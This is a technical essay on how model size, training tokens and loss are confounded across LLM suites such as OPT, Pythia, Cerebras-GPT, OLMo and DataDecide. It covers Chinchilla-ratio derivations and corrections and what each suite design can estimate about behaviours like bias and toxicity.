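An ability is commonly called emergent if large models have it and small ones don't. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose instead calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't.

They first trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. Scores for all three sizes followed the same curve when plotted against loss. On trivia questions the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 means the score rises every time the loss falls. On four harder sets, including school mathematics problems and MMLU (a test of 57 academic subjects), every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about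 2.2. The threshold on MMLU remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it.

Their second experiment is stronger evidence on size and data because it uses a crossed design, training each of several model sizes on several amounts of text. They trained 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. They matched each learning-rate schedule to its token budget, which avoids the learning-rate problem with checkpoints. Models with the same loss again scored about the same, regardless of size or amount of training text. But all 28 were near chance on the four harder sets, so the evidence for the threshold comes from the three large runs.

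A loss threshold has a consequence for any fixed-token suite. With D fixed, Du and colleagues write the loss as L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that any size could reach with that much data. If an ability appears once loss falls below T, it appears at the size

N = N₀ × (T − L∞)^(−1/α).

More data lowers L∞, so the ability appears in a smaller model. If L∞ is above T, the ability does not appear at any size. An ability that emerges at 13 billion parameters in OPT could therefore emerge at a different size in a suite trained on more text, even if size has no effect of its own.

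### Later support and challenges

The strongest later support for loss as a better guide than size applies when the training corpus is held constant. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of training at a time. They measured test performance by the loss on the correct answer. Model size, context length and most optimizer settings barely changed the relation between general loss and this test loss. Tokenizer and architecture had small effects, but changing the training corpus shifted the relation substantially.

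Two of their 417-million-parameter models were each trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other from a version of the Pile. The Pile model had the lower average loss on five general collections of text (3.41 against 3.58) but the higher average loss on the correct answers to five tests (4.68 against 4.04), so ranking the two by general loss gives the wrong order for the tests. Even models trained on the Pile and on its deduplicated version followed slightly different curves, which is a reason not to plot Pythia's two sets of models together against loss.

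Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, plotted test results against loss and found that runs of different sizes, with different ways of stretching a limited supply of data, fell on a single curve. Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence and treat it as valid only while the training data stay fixed.

That condition explains some of the apparent counterexamples. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that publicly available models with the same validation loss can perform differently on tests, but such models usually differ in training data. Its broader point, that an average over all tokens can hide changes in the few that matter for a particular skill, still holds for a single corpus. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports results that are harder to explain by differences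 in training data. It compares models of the same family, size and tokens per parameter that differ only in weight decay. In some cases, models with similar loss performed differently on later tasks, or the model with lower loss did worse.

None of these studies tested whether bias or toxicity follows the same curves as accuracy, and the contrasted text in OPT is a reason not to assume that it does.

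### What loss can and can't separate

Loss is a useful measure of scale because it combines N and D in one number and also reflects how well a run went. The restarts and lowered learning rates of the 175B run affect its loss but not its parameter count. Poor training settings can also distort the results of small models. Lourie and colleagues ran random searches over these settings and found that 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result for a 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter one.

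Loss per token depends on the length of the tokens, so comparing it between suites takes care. Dividing the loss by the average number of bytes per token and by the natural logarithm of 2 gives bits per byte. A loss of 1.72 is 0.62 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes, but 0.50 if they average five. This corrects only for the tokenizer. The models must still be tested on the same held-out text, and a suite trained on similar text has an advantage on it. The perplexity of 8 in Xia and colleagues' results and the loss of 2.2 in Du and colleagues' results, which corresponds to a perplexity of 9, are therefore not two measurements of the same threshold.

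Loss also can't show whether parameters or data caused a change. Among the finished models of a fixed-token suite, loss normally falls as size rises, so plotting a behaviour against loss instead of size just relabels the horizontal axis. Separating the effects of size and loss requires models that reach the same loss with different combinations of size and training data, and OPT's checkpoints provide these only over part of the range. The 175B model passed the 125M model's final perplexity early in its run, but only large models reach the lowest perplexities, and there an effect of size would look the same as an effect of loss.

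## What changes with model size when Cerebras-GPT gives each parameter 20 tokens?

Each Cerebras-GPT model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the training text grows in proportion to model size. The ratio comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, whose loss formula also shows when a single ratio can be the best use of compute at every model size.

### Deriving the ratio

The derivation starts from the same loss formula as in the discussion of OPT:

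loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

With a fixed compute budget C, more parameters mean fewer tokens, because 6 × N × D has to equal C. Replacing D with C / (6N) leaves N as the only unknown:

loss = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β.

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

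α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β.

If the exponents are similar, the best model is therefore one in which too few parameters and too little data add about equally to the loss. Combining this condition with the budget gives the best ratio of tokens to parameters:

D / N = (βB / αA)^(2/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

When α = β, the last exponent is zero, so the same ratio is best at every compute budget. The best ratio rises with compute if α is larger than β and falls if α is smaller.

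Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways, using more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They first trained each size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They then fixed nine compute budgets and found the model size with the lowest loss for each. Both methods gave about 20 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, with parameters and tokens growing at nearly the same rate. The third method fitted the formula directly and gave a different result, with the best ratio rising from 27 tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters to about 61 at 67 billion.

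### Corrections to the original fit

The third estimate was wrong because of a mistake in the fitting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. The new values were 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, compared with 0.339 and 0.285 in the original fit. A lead author of the original paper confirmed that the team's program had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, so it stopped searching too early. The original paper also rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

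The original coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods. The standard error of each exponent is about 0.02, as large as the difference between them, so the data are consistent with a constant ratio but don't prove one. With the corrected coefficients, the formula's best ratio is 25 tokens per parameter at the compute used to train the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 20 at the compute used for the largest.

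The parameter counts were also in doubt. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the counts listed for the original models differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' dimensions. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same number, the best ratio changed but was still constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio vary with compute.

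Including or leaving out embeddings is roughly like adding the same number to every parameter count. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this choice partly explains why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training tokens. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's rule multiplies both by about 3.2.

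*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in Chinchilla's second method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. *Skaling* (2026) tests a different loss formula and reports smaller errors than with the original in most comparisons. A different formula may also change the condition for a constant ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Seven models on one curve

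The table lists the main suite. Loss is measured on held-out text from the Pile, and the share is each model's training tokens divided by the 371 billion in the Pile's training set.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of the Pile | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 2.2 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.6% | 2.608 |
| 256M | 5.1 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4% | 2.349 |
| 590M | 11.8 billion | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2% | 2.181 |
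| 1.3B | 26.3 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 7.1% | 1.997 |
| 2.7B | 53.0 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 14% | 1.834 |
| 6.7B | 133.2 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 36% | 1.704 |
| 13B | 257.1 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 69% | 1.572 |

When the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, compute grows roughly with the square of model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count rises about 116-fold and compute about 8,800-fold. Compute rises somewhat less than the square because the operations that 6 × N × D omits make up a larger share of the total in small models.

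The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter holds across model sizes only if the parameter count includes embeddings. Embeddings make up 36% of the 111M model and 2% of the 13B model, so without them the smallest model has 31 tokens per parameter and the largest has about 20.

Dey and colleagues fitted this curve to the suite:

loss = (C / (5.984 × 10²²))^(−0.0737) + 0.5066.

Using ten times the compute cuts the first term by about 16%. A similar curve fitted only to the models up to 6.7B predicted the 13B model's loss to within 0.5%. Average accuracy on seven common-sense and language tests also followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as Cerebras-GPT models grew. The lines for Pythia and OPT bent, as expected when larger models are trained on no more text than smaller ones.

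Hoffmann's team had used a different corpus, so Dey's team checked the ratio on the Pile by training 111M, 256M and 590M models at several ratios around 20. The best results were between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, and loss barely changed between 20 and 40. Loss varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.35%, and most differences between ratios were no larger.

They also estimated the cost of missing the best ratio from one of Hoffmann's charts. For a model with r tokens per parameter,

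fractional increase in loss = 0.023 × (½ × ln(r / 20))².

Halving or doubling the ratio of tokens to parameters raises loss by about 0.3% at the same compute, which is less than the variation between seeds. At the ratios of Pythia's 2.8B and 410M models (108 and 740), the formula gives increases of 1.6% and 7.5%. The measured losses of these models are about 1.8% and 6.6% above the Cerebras-GPT curve. So 20 is a reasonable choice, but a suite trained at 15 or 30 would have had almost the same losses for its compute.

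### Equal size or equal compute

Pythia's models have lower loss than Cerebras-GPT models of the same size, except at the top of the range, but higher loss than Cerebras-GPT models trained with the same compute. For example, the 2.7B Cerebras-GPT model has a loss 0.114 higher than Pythia's 2.8B model, but 0.137 lower than Pythia's 410M model, which used about the same compute.

The loss formula explains both results. The last two columns of the table give its parameter and data terms, calculated with the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues.

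| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Measured loss | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 20 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.834 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 108 | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.720 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Pythia 410M | 740 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.971 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

Pythia's 2.8B model has about the same parameter term as the Cerebras-GPT model but a smaller data term, because it trained on nearly six times as much text. Training on it took more than five times the compute. The 410M model trained on the same amount of text as the 2.8B model, but its parameter term is too large for the extra text to offset. The formula predicts a gap of about 0.12 in each comparison, close to the measured gaps, even though its coefficients come from a different corpus and tokenizer.

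Comparing suites at equal size is useful for choosing a model that will fit on a particular computer, and comparing them at equal compute is useful for deciding how to spend a training budget. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, and the suites' ranking on stereotype scores also depends on the comparison.

The gap in loss between Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models of similar size shrinks as the models grow. Near 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, Cerebras-GPT's loss is higher by 0.204, 0.114 and 0.078. Its 13B model has a loss 0.010 lower than that of Pythia's 12B model, which trained on 25 tokens per parameter and used almost the same compute. That difference is about 0.6%, too small to mean much when each model was trained only once.

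Between about 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, loss falls by 0.425 in Cerebras-GPT and by 0.211 in Pythia. A behaviour that depended only on loss would therefore appear about twice as sensitive to model size in Cerebras-GPT, because its larger models also trained on more text.

Some of the difference between the suites may have other causes. They use different tokenizers, which Dey and colleagues corrected for when comparing losses. They also encode token positions and arrange the parts of each layer differently, and nobody has measured how much these choices matter here.

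### Larger models train on more of the Pile

The Pile's training set contains 371 billion tokens with Cerebras-GPT's tokenizer. Pythia's count is lower, at 334 billion, probably because its tokenizer was designed for the Pile and needs fewer tokens for the same text. Cerebras-GPT's 111M model trained on about 0.6% of the Pile and its 13B model on about 69%.

Larger Cerebras-GPT models therefore trained on more distinct documents as well as more tokens. Dey's team shuffled the whole training set, so the text each model trained on should be close to a random sample of it. If so, a passage that occurs once in the Pile has a 0.6% chance of being in the 111M model's sample and a 69% chance of being in the 13B model's. For a passage that occurs ten times in separate documents, the chances are about 6% and almost 100%.

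This affects any test of which facts or passages models can reproduce from their training data. If the 13B model can complete a rare passage and the 111M model can't, the smaller model may never have trained on that passage. That explanation can't apply to Pythia, whose models all train on the same text. A constant-ratio suite could avoid the problem by drawing all its text from a small fixed set of documents, but the larger models would then train on each document many more times than the smaller ones.

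### Training settings and maximal update parameterization

Several training settings also change along the suite. The step counts in the table are training tokens divided by batch size.

| Model | Tokens per step | Steps | Peak learning rate | Learning-rate decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 0.25 million | 9,000 | 0.0006 | linear |
| 256M | 0.54 million | 9,400 | 0.0006 | linear |
| 590M | 0.54 million | 22,000 | 0.0002 | linear |
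| 1.3B | 1.08 million | 24,000 | 0.0002 | cosine |
| 2.7B | 1.08 million | 49,000 | 0.0002 | cosine |
| 6.7B | 2.13 million | 63,000 | 0.00012 | linear |
| 13B | 1.47, then 2.21 million | 135,000 | 0.00012 | cosine |

The learning rate rose over the first 375 million tokens in every run, which is 17% of the 111M model's training but only about 0.15% of the 13B model's. The team enlarged the 13B model's batches after 84 billion tokens, when the gap between its training and held-out losses began to widen. The ratio of width to number of layers also rises, from about 80 in the five smaller models to 128 in the two largest.

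Dey and colleagues found it hard to predict good settings for each new size, and the seven models scatter around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of 0.66%. They therefore trained a second set of five models, from 111M to 2.7B, with maximal update parameterization, a method for using the same settings at every width.

In ordinary training, the same learning rate has a stronger effect in a wider model. Each number a layer computes is a sum over the whole width of the previous layer, so many small parameter changes can add up to a large change in that number. Maximal update parameterization compensates by adjusting the settings for width. In a model four times as wide as a small reference model, the main layers have a quarter of the learning rate, and their initial random parameters have a quarter of the variance. The method also rescales some of the numbers passing between layers.

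The team searched for good settings with 200 short runs of a 40-million-parameter model and then used them for all five larger models. Loss averaged 0.43% below the main suite's curve, and the reported scatter fell from 0.66% to 0.04%. But the 256M and 2.7B models had slightly higher loss than their counterparts in the main suite. The researchers think they were lucky with the settings of the original 2.7B model.

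A repeat of the experiment would probably show more scatter than 0.04%. Changing only the random seed moves loss by about 0.35%, so it must be partly chance that five single runs landed within 0.04% of a smooth trend. The rounded losses and compute figures in the paper give a scatter closer to 0.16%, which is still only a quarter of the main suite's. The method makes it less likely that a bump in a trend comes from one model's poorly chosen learning rate, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data, because these models also trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

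### When a different ratio is optimal

The best ratio of tokens to parameters may depend on the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on a web corpus and on computer code, and parameters and tokens again grew at similar rates, but the ratio can still differ between datasets. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fitted the loss formula separately to 11 datasets drawn from two newer web corpora, using 53 models for each. The best ratio was typically 10 to 12 tokens per parameter and showed no clear trend with compute.

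In the 2025 experiments, the ratio was similar whether the researchers filtered the text heavily or not at all, so the result doesn't show that better data lower the ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues that did find such an effect. The 2025 models had a newer architecture than Cerebras-GPT, which could account for some of the difference. By this estimate, Cerebras-GPT's models would be somewhat overtrained, though according to the penalty formula this would raise their loss by well under 1%.

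The purpose of the model matters much more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter applies only to a fixed training budget. Using the model afterwards takes about two operations per parameter for each token. When Dey and colleagues included this compute, most of their models needed less in total than Pythia models with the same loss, until each model had processed about 200 billion tokens in use. Beyond that, Pythia's long training of small models begins to reduce total compute.

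The case for overtraining is stronger if a model gets several attempts at each question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, set one budget for training and another for answering. With k attempts, answering costs about 2 × N × k operations per token, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

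1 − (1 − p)^k.

The models compared here were all trained with the same compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. Its answering budget allowed 27 attempts, and at least one was right for 49.9% of the passages. The best model near the usual ratio had 455 million parameters. Its budget allowed about two attempts, and it succeeded on 27.3% of the passages. Overtrained models also did better on the other seven tests, although some scores were very low, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of science questions.

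Counting a question as solved when any attempt is right assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. All the models in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, so the advice to overtrain much larger models is an extrapolation.

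## What else changes between model sizes in OLMo's later recipes?

The Allen Institute for AI revises the OLMo recipe with each generation, mainly to build stronger open models. The resulting models are much closer to current practice than Pythia, OPT or Cerebras-GPT. But two OLMo models of different sizes usually differ in several other ways too, and in far more if they come from different generations.

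### Training in stages

The first OLMo models were trained in a single stage, in which the learning rate rose to a peak and then fell linearly to a tenth of that peak. Groeneveld and colleagues found that they could improve the 7B model by training it for another 1,000 steps, about 4 billion tokens, while reducing the learning rate to zero.

OLMo 2 has a second training stage called midtraining. The first stage, main pretraining, takes at least 90% of the compute and uses mostly web pages. Midtraining then lowers the learning rate steadily to zero while the model trains on selected text, including the best web pages, academic papers, example instructions and synthetic maths problems.

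Midtraining changes the learning rate and the data at the same time. To separate the two, Walsh and colleagues trained copies of the same 7B model, each on 50 billion tokens of a different data mixture.

| Text used in midtraining | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 69.6 | 63.2 | 28.5 |
| Same mix as main pretraining | 74.0 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
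| Selected web pages, maths and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain on multiple-choice tests came from lowering the learning rate, since it appeared even with the old data. The gain in maths came entirely from the new data. The scores in the maths column are based on a sample of 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

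A small amount of text can have a large effect at this stage. In another test, a mixture of 576 million tokens, equal to about 0.01% of the text the model had already trained on, raised the score on the same 200 questions from 28.5 to 63.5. About a third of the mixture was maths.

Most OLMo 2 models are also parameter-by-parameter averages of several models, made by repeating midtraining from the same starting point with the text in a different order each time. The team tested this on six data mixtures. The average of three models matched or beat the best single model except on one mixture, where the maths score fell from 60.5 to 43.0, although the team reports that it always did.

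Olmo 3 adds a third stage, long-context extension, which trains the model on long documents, many of them scientific PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues used sequences of 8,192 tokens in the first two stages. After the third stage, the models can handle about 65,000 tokens at once.

### The recipes side by side

| Model | Main pretraining (tokens) | Later stages (tokens) | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate | Tokens per step |
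|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 trillion | none | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 4 million |
| OLMo 7B | 2.46 trillion | none | 350 | 0.0003 | 4 million |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 50 billion | 4,100 | 0.0004 | 2 million |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.90 trillion | 3 runs of 50 billion | 580 | 0.0003 | 4 million |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 3 runs of 100 billion, 1 of 300 billion | 430 | 0.0009 | 8 million |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | 3 runs of 100 billion, 1 of 300 billion | 210 | 0.0006 | 8 million |
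| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion, then 50 billion | 870 | 0.0003 | 4 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 2 runs of 100 billion, then 100 billion | 180 | 0.0006 | 8 million |

The ratios use the sizes in the model names, and those sizes can be misleading for small models. The compute that Walsh and colleagues list for OLMo 2 1B implies about 1.4 billion parameters, which would put its ratio nearer 2,800. The team built it mainly for experiments.

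All eight models are heavily overtrained by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Even the lowest ratio, for Olmo 3 32B, is nine times that.

Averaging models also makes "training tokens" ambiguous. The usual total for OLMo 2 7B, 4.05 trillion, counts all three midtraining runs, but each of the three averaged models trained on only 3.95 trillion. The total for the 13B model is 5.6 trillion, but the most that any one of its averaged models trained on is 5.3 trillion.

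### Comparing sizes within one generation

The original OLMo pair, 1B and 7B, is the simplest. Both models trained on the same 2-trillion-token sample of the Dolma corpus, in the same order and with the same batch size. The 7B model then began a second pass in a new order, which gave it 23% more tokens. The peak learning rates differ slightly, and the 1B model uses one embedding table for both input and output, while the 7B model uses separate ones.

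In OLMo 2, the number of training tokens rises with size, but much more slowly than the parameter count. From 7B to 32B, the parameters grow 4.6-fold and the tokens 1.6-fold, so tokens per parameter fall to about a third. Several other things change too:

- The main corpus holds 3.90 trillion tokens. The 7B model trained on it about once, and the 32B model about one and a half times.
- The peak learning rate is lowest at 7B and highest at 13B.
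- The 13B and 32B models have the same width, and the 32B model gets its extra parameters largely from having 64 layers instead of 40. It also uses a cheaper form of attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens.
- The midtraining text differs. Maths makes up 21% of the 50-billion-token mixture used for the 1B and 7B models, but 11% of the 300-billion-token mixture used for the larger two. Academic papers rise from 6% to 19%.
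- The 1B model is a single run, the 7B model an average of three and the larger models averages of four.

The learning rates probably matter less than they seem to. Walsh and colleagues tried peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012 and found almost the same loss once the rate had fallen to zero. Early in training, higher rates gave lower loss, and the 0.0003 run took more than 200 billion tokens to overtake the 0.0006 run. A comparison of early checkpoints from the 7B and 13B models could therefore show an effect of the learning rate that disappears by the end of training.

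Midtraining matters more, because it changes how steeply scores rise with size:

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests, before midtraining | 31.9 | 53.0 | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| Average of ten tests, after midtraining | 43.7 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| GSM8K, before midtraining | 3.3 | 24.1 | 37.3 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, after midtraining | 43.8 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 78.8 |

On GSM8K, OLMo 2's 32B model was 32 points ahead of the 7B model before midtraining and 11 points ahead afterwards. The midtraining data include GSM8K's own training questions and synthetic problems modelled on them, which helped the smaller models most. Both gaps are correct, so any trend measured on OLMo 2 needs to be reported with the training stage the models come from.

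Post-training can produce its own trend across model sizes. Walsh and colleagues turned the OLMo 2 models into assistants by training them first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After the first step, the four sizes scored between 93.2 and 94.6 on a collection of safety tests, where higher is safer. After all three steps, the 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B assistants scored 87.6, 93.3, 89.7 and 85.9.

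Safety appears to fall with size across the finished 7B, 13B and 32B models, but most of the 32B model's decline came in the reinforcement learning step, which lowered its score by 6.0 points and the 7B model's by 0.4. The team also used a revised set of example answers for the 1B and 32B models. These scores can't show whether size made the 32B model more vulnerable to the later steps or whether differences in the steps themselves caused the larger decline.

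The two Olmo 3 models come closest to a fixed-token design. Across all stages, the 32B model trained on about 5% fewer tokens than the 7B model, so tokens per parameter fall slightly faster than size rises. But their learning-rate schedules differ. The 7B schedule was originally 5 trillion tokens long, and the team stretched its second half to cover a full pass through the corpus. Comparing only two sizes can show a difference between them, but not the shape of a trend.

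### Why the generations don't form a scale

The recipe changes too much between the first OLMo, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 to put them on one chart, even though combining them would give more model sizes and a wider range of training tokens.

| | OLMo | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corpus | Dolma: 82% web pages, 13% code, 3% Reddit | 95% web pages, 2% code, no separate Reddit collection | New mix of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources |
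| Tokenizer vocabulary | about 50,000 tokens | about 100,000 tokens | same as OLMo 2 |
| Text length in main pretraining | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Attention | all earlier tokens | all earlier tokens | last 4,096 tokens in three layers out of four |
| Stages before post-training | 1 | 2 | 3 |

OLMo 2 also changed how it initializes weights and where it normalizes activations, both to prevent sudden jumps in loss. Because it uses a new tokenizer, a trillion tokens is not the same amount of text as in the first generation.

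An April 2024 update to the first OLMo raised the 7B model's MMLU score from 28.3%, where guessing gives 25%, to 54.3% at the same size and with about the same training compute. The developers focused on better data mixtures and on the order in which the model saw the data, though they also doubled the text length and made a change for stability.

Olmo 3 improved most over OLMo 2 on computer code. Its 7B model averages 30.7 on a group of coding tests, compared with 10.4 for the OLMo 2 7B model and 20.5 for the OLMo 2 32B model. A chart of code scores against parameters that mixed the two generations would therefore show a 7B model well above one more than four times its size. Some other scores fell between generations, from 70.8 to 60.4 on *Jeopardy!* trivia questions for the 7B model and from 62.2 to 53.8 on medical exam questions for the 32B model.

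Plotting behaviour against loss doesn't solve the problem here, though it works fairly well within one corpus. OLMo 2 had a higher training loss than the April 2024 model even though it did better on tests. Walsh and colleagues attribute this to the change in training text.

In a 2026 study of the output layers of three Pythia models and OLMo 2 7B, He and colleagues also declined to treat OLMo 2 as a point on Pythia's scaling axis, because its architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule all differ. They used it to check whether their Pythia findings also appear in a different kind of model. Safety researchers could sensibly use OLMo the same way. If a bias rises with size in Pythia and also from 7B to 32B in OLMo 2, it is less likely to be a quirk of one recipe.

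### Following one model through training

OLMo is most useful for studying how a single model changes during training. For OLMo 2, the institute released the full training data, code, training logs and thousands of checkpoints, so researchers can find out what text a model had already trained on when a behaviour appeared. They can do this over trillions of tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion. The model's parameter count, architecture and tokenizer stay fixed throughout.

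This allows questions such as:

- At what point does a model begin to prefer stereotyped sentences, and does the preference keep growing?
- How many times had a passage occurred in the training text before the model could repeat it?
- Does midtraining on selected data make a model more or less likely to produce toxic text?
- Does a model become harder to fine-tune after very long training? (Researchers have run such experiments on OLMo checkpoints.)

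Walsh and colleagues used this kind of record to find the batches on which loss suddenly jumped. These batches contained many documents that repeated the same short sequence. Removing such documents made jumps in the size of the parameter updates less frequent. However, a sequence that caused a jump in a larger model might not do so in a smaller one trained on the same data, or in the same model after the data was reshuffled.

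He and colleagues found that the output layer of OLMo 2 7B changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through main pretraining, compared with 0.4% to 1.1% in Pythia, although the OLMo 2 result wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12). The timing looks similar as a share of training but not as an amount of text. Based on the step numbers and batch sizes, the period of greatest change runs from about 1 to 3 billion tokens in Pythia and from about 38 to 117 billion in OLMo 2.

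Olmo 3 has no public checkpoint between the start of training and step 1,000, so it can't be used to study the earliest changes. This is partly why He and colleagues chose OLMo 2. The learning rate also changes over the course of a run, so if a behaviour shifts during midtraining, the cause could be either the new text or the falling learning rate. Separating the two takes an extra run on the old text, like the one in the first table above.

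The later OLMo recipes also lack a set of repeated runs at these sizes like the one for small Pythia models. The closest comparison is from the first generation, when Groeneveld and colleagues trained 7B models on two computer clusters with different makes of chip. The two runs had nearly identical test scores by 2 trillion tokens, which is reassuring about average performance but provides little evidence about noisier measures such as bias scores.

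### DataDecide: many corpora at one ratio

The same institute has built a suite for controlled comparisons. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They used three random seeds for every combination, making 1,050 models in all. Only the 1B models have three complete runs, because the second and third runs stop early at smaller sizes.

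The corpora include well-known public collections, mixtures of them, and versions with particular sources removed or stricter quality filters. Every model trains on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal ratio, so the smallest trains on 0.4 billion tokens and the largest on 100 billion. Like Cerebras-GPT, DataDecide is a constant-ratio design, but its models are overtrained. Batch size and learning rate follow a formula based on model size. From the smallest model to the largest, batch size rises from about 65,000 to 1.4 million tokens per step, and the peak learning rate falls from 0.014 to 0.0021.

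Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can show which corpus will be best for a larger one. They compared 25 corpora, which make 300 possible pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the corpus that gave the better average score on ten multiple-choice tests at a small size also did so at 1B. With 150M models, this was true for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Training a 150M model takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B model.

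They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through several small sizes and extending it to 1B. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. This is a little surprising, because ranking at one size fails when one corpus overtakes another as models grow, and they often saw this happen.

Some tests were much easier to predict than others. A test works well if scores differ widely between corpora but little between seeds. On most tests, the standard deviation between seeds at 1B was up to 2 percentage points for some corpora, enough to reverse a close comparison. Replacing the small models' accuracy with the probability they gave to the correct answer often helped. On two tests of writing code, this raised the share of correct decisions from about chance to 80%, because the small models almost never wrote working code but did differ in the probability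 they gave it.

DataDecide states that its results cover only one ratio of tokens to parameters. They don't show whether the best corpus at 100 tokens per parameter is still the best at 580, the ratio of the OLMo 2 7B model. A small, very clean corpus might do well in a short run but lose its advantage once a longer run has to repeat it. The single ratio also means that model size and training tokens always rise together, so the suite can separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of scale, but can't separate the effects of parameter count and token count.

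For safety research, the variety of corpora may be the most valuable part of DataDecide. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Reddit conversations made OPT more toxic, but they had no matching model trained without that data. DataDecide includes models trained on one corpus with and without its Reddit text, at all 14 sizes and with repeated seeds. Magnusson and colleagues didn't measure toxicity, but the models are public, so others could measure it without training new ones.

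## Which effects can each design estimate, and what would separate size from data?

In Pythia and OPT, the parameter count increases while the token count stays fixed, whereas in Cerebras-GPT and DataDecide both increase together. If a behaviour depends on both, the slope of its change with parameter count will differ between the two kinds of suite, and sometimes even have the opposite sign.

### A simple model of a behaviour score

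Let S be a score for some behaviour, such as the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the stereotyped version. Suppose that

S = a + b × log N + c × log D.

With base-10 logarithms, b is the change in score, in points, when the parameter count grows tenfold and the training tokens stay the same, and c is the change when the tokens grow tenfold and the parameter count stays the same.

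In a fixed-token suite, c × log D is the same for every model, so the slope against log N is b. In a constant-ratio suite, D = r × N for some ratio r, which means that log D = log r + log N. Substituting this gives

S = (a + c × log r) + (b + c) × log N,

so the slope is b + c. If every model uses the same training compute, D = C / (6N). Log D then falls by exactly as much as log N rises, and the slope is b − c.

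Many charts put compute on the horizontal axis instead. In a fixed-token suite, compute is proportional to the parameter count, so the slope is still b. In a constant-ratio suite, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Ten times the compute then gives only about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, which halves the slope.

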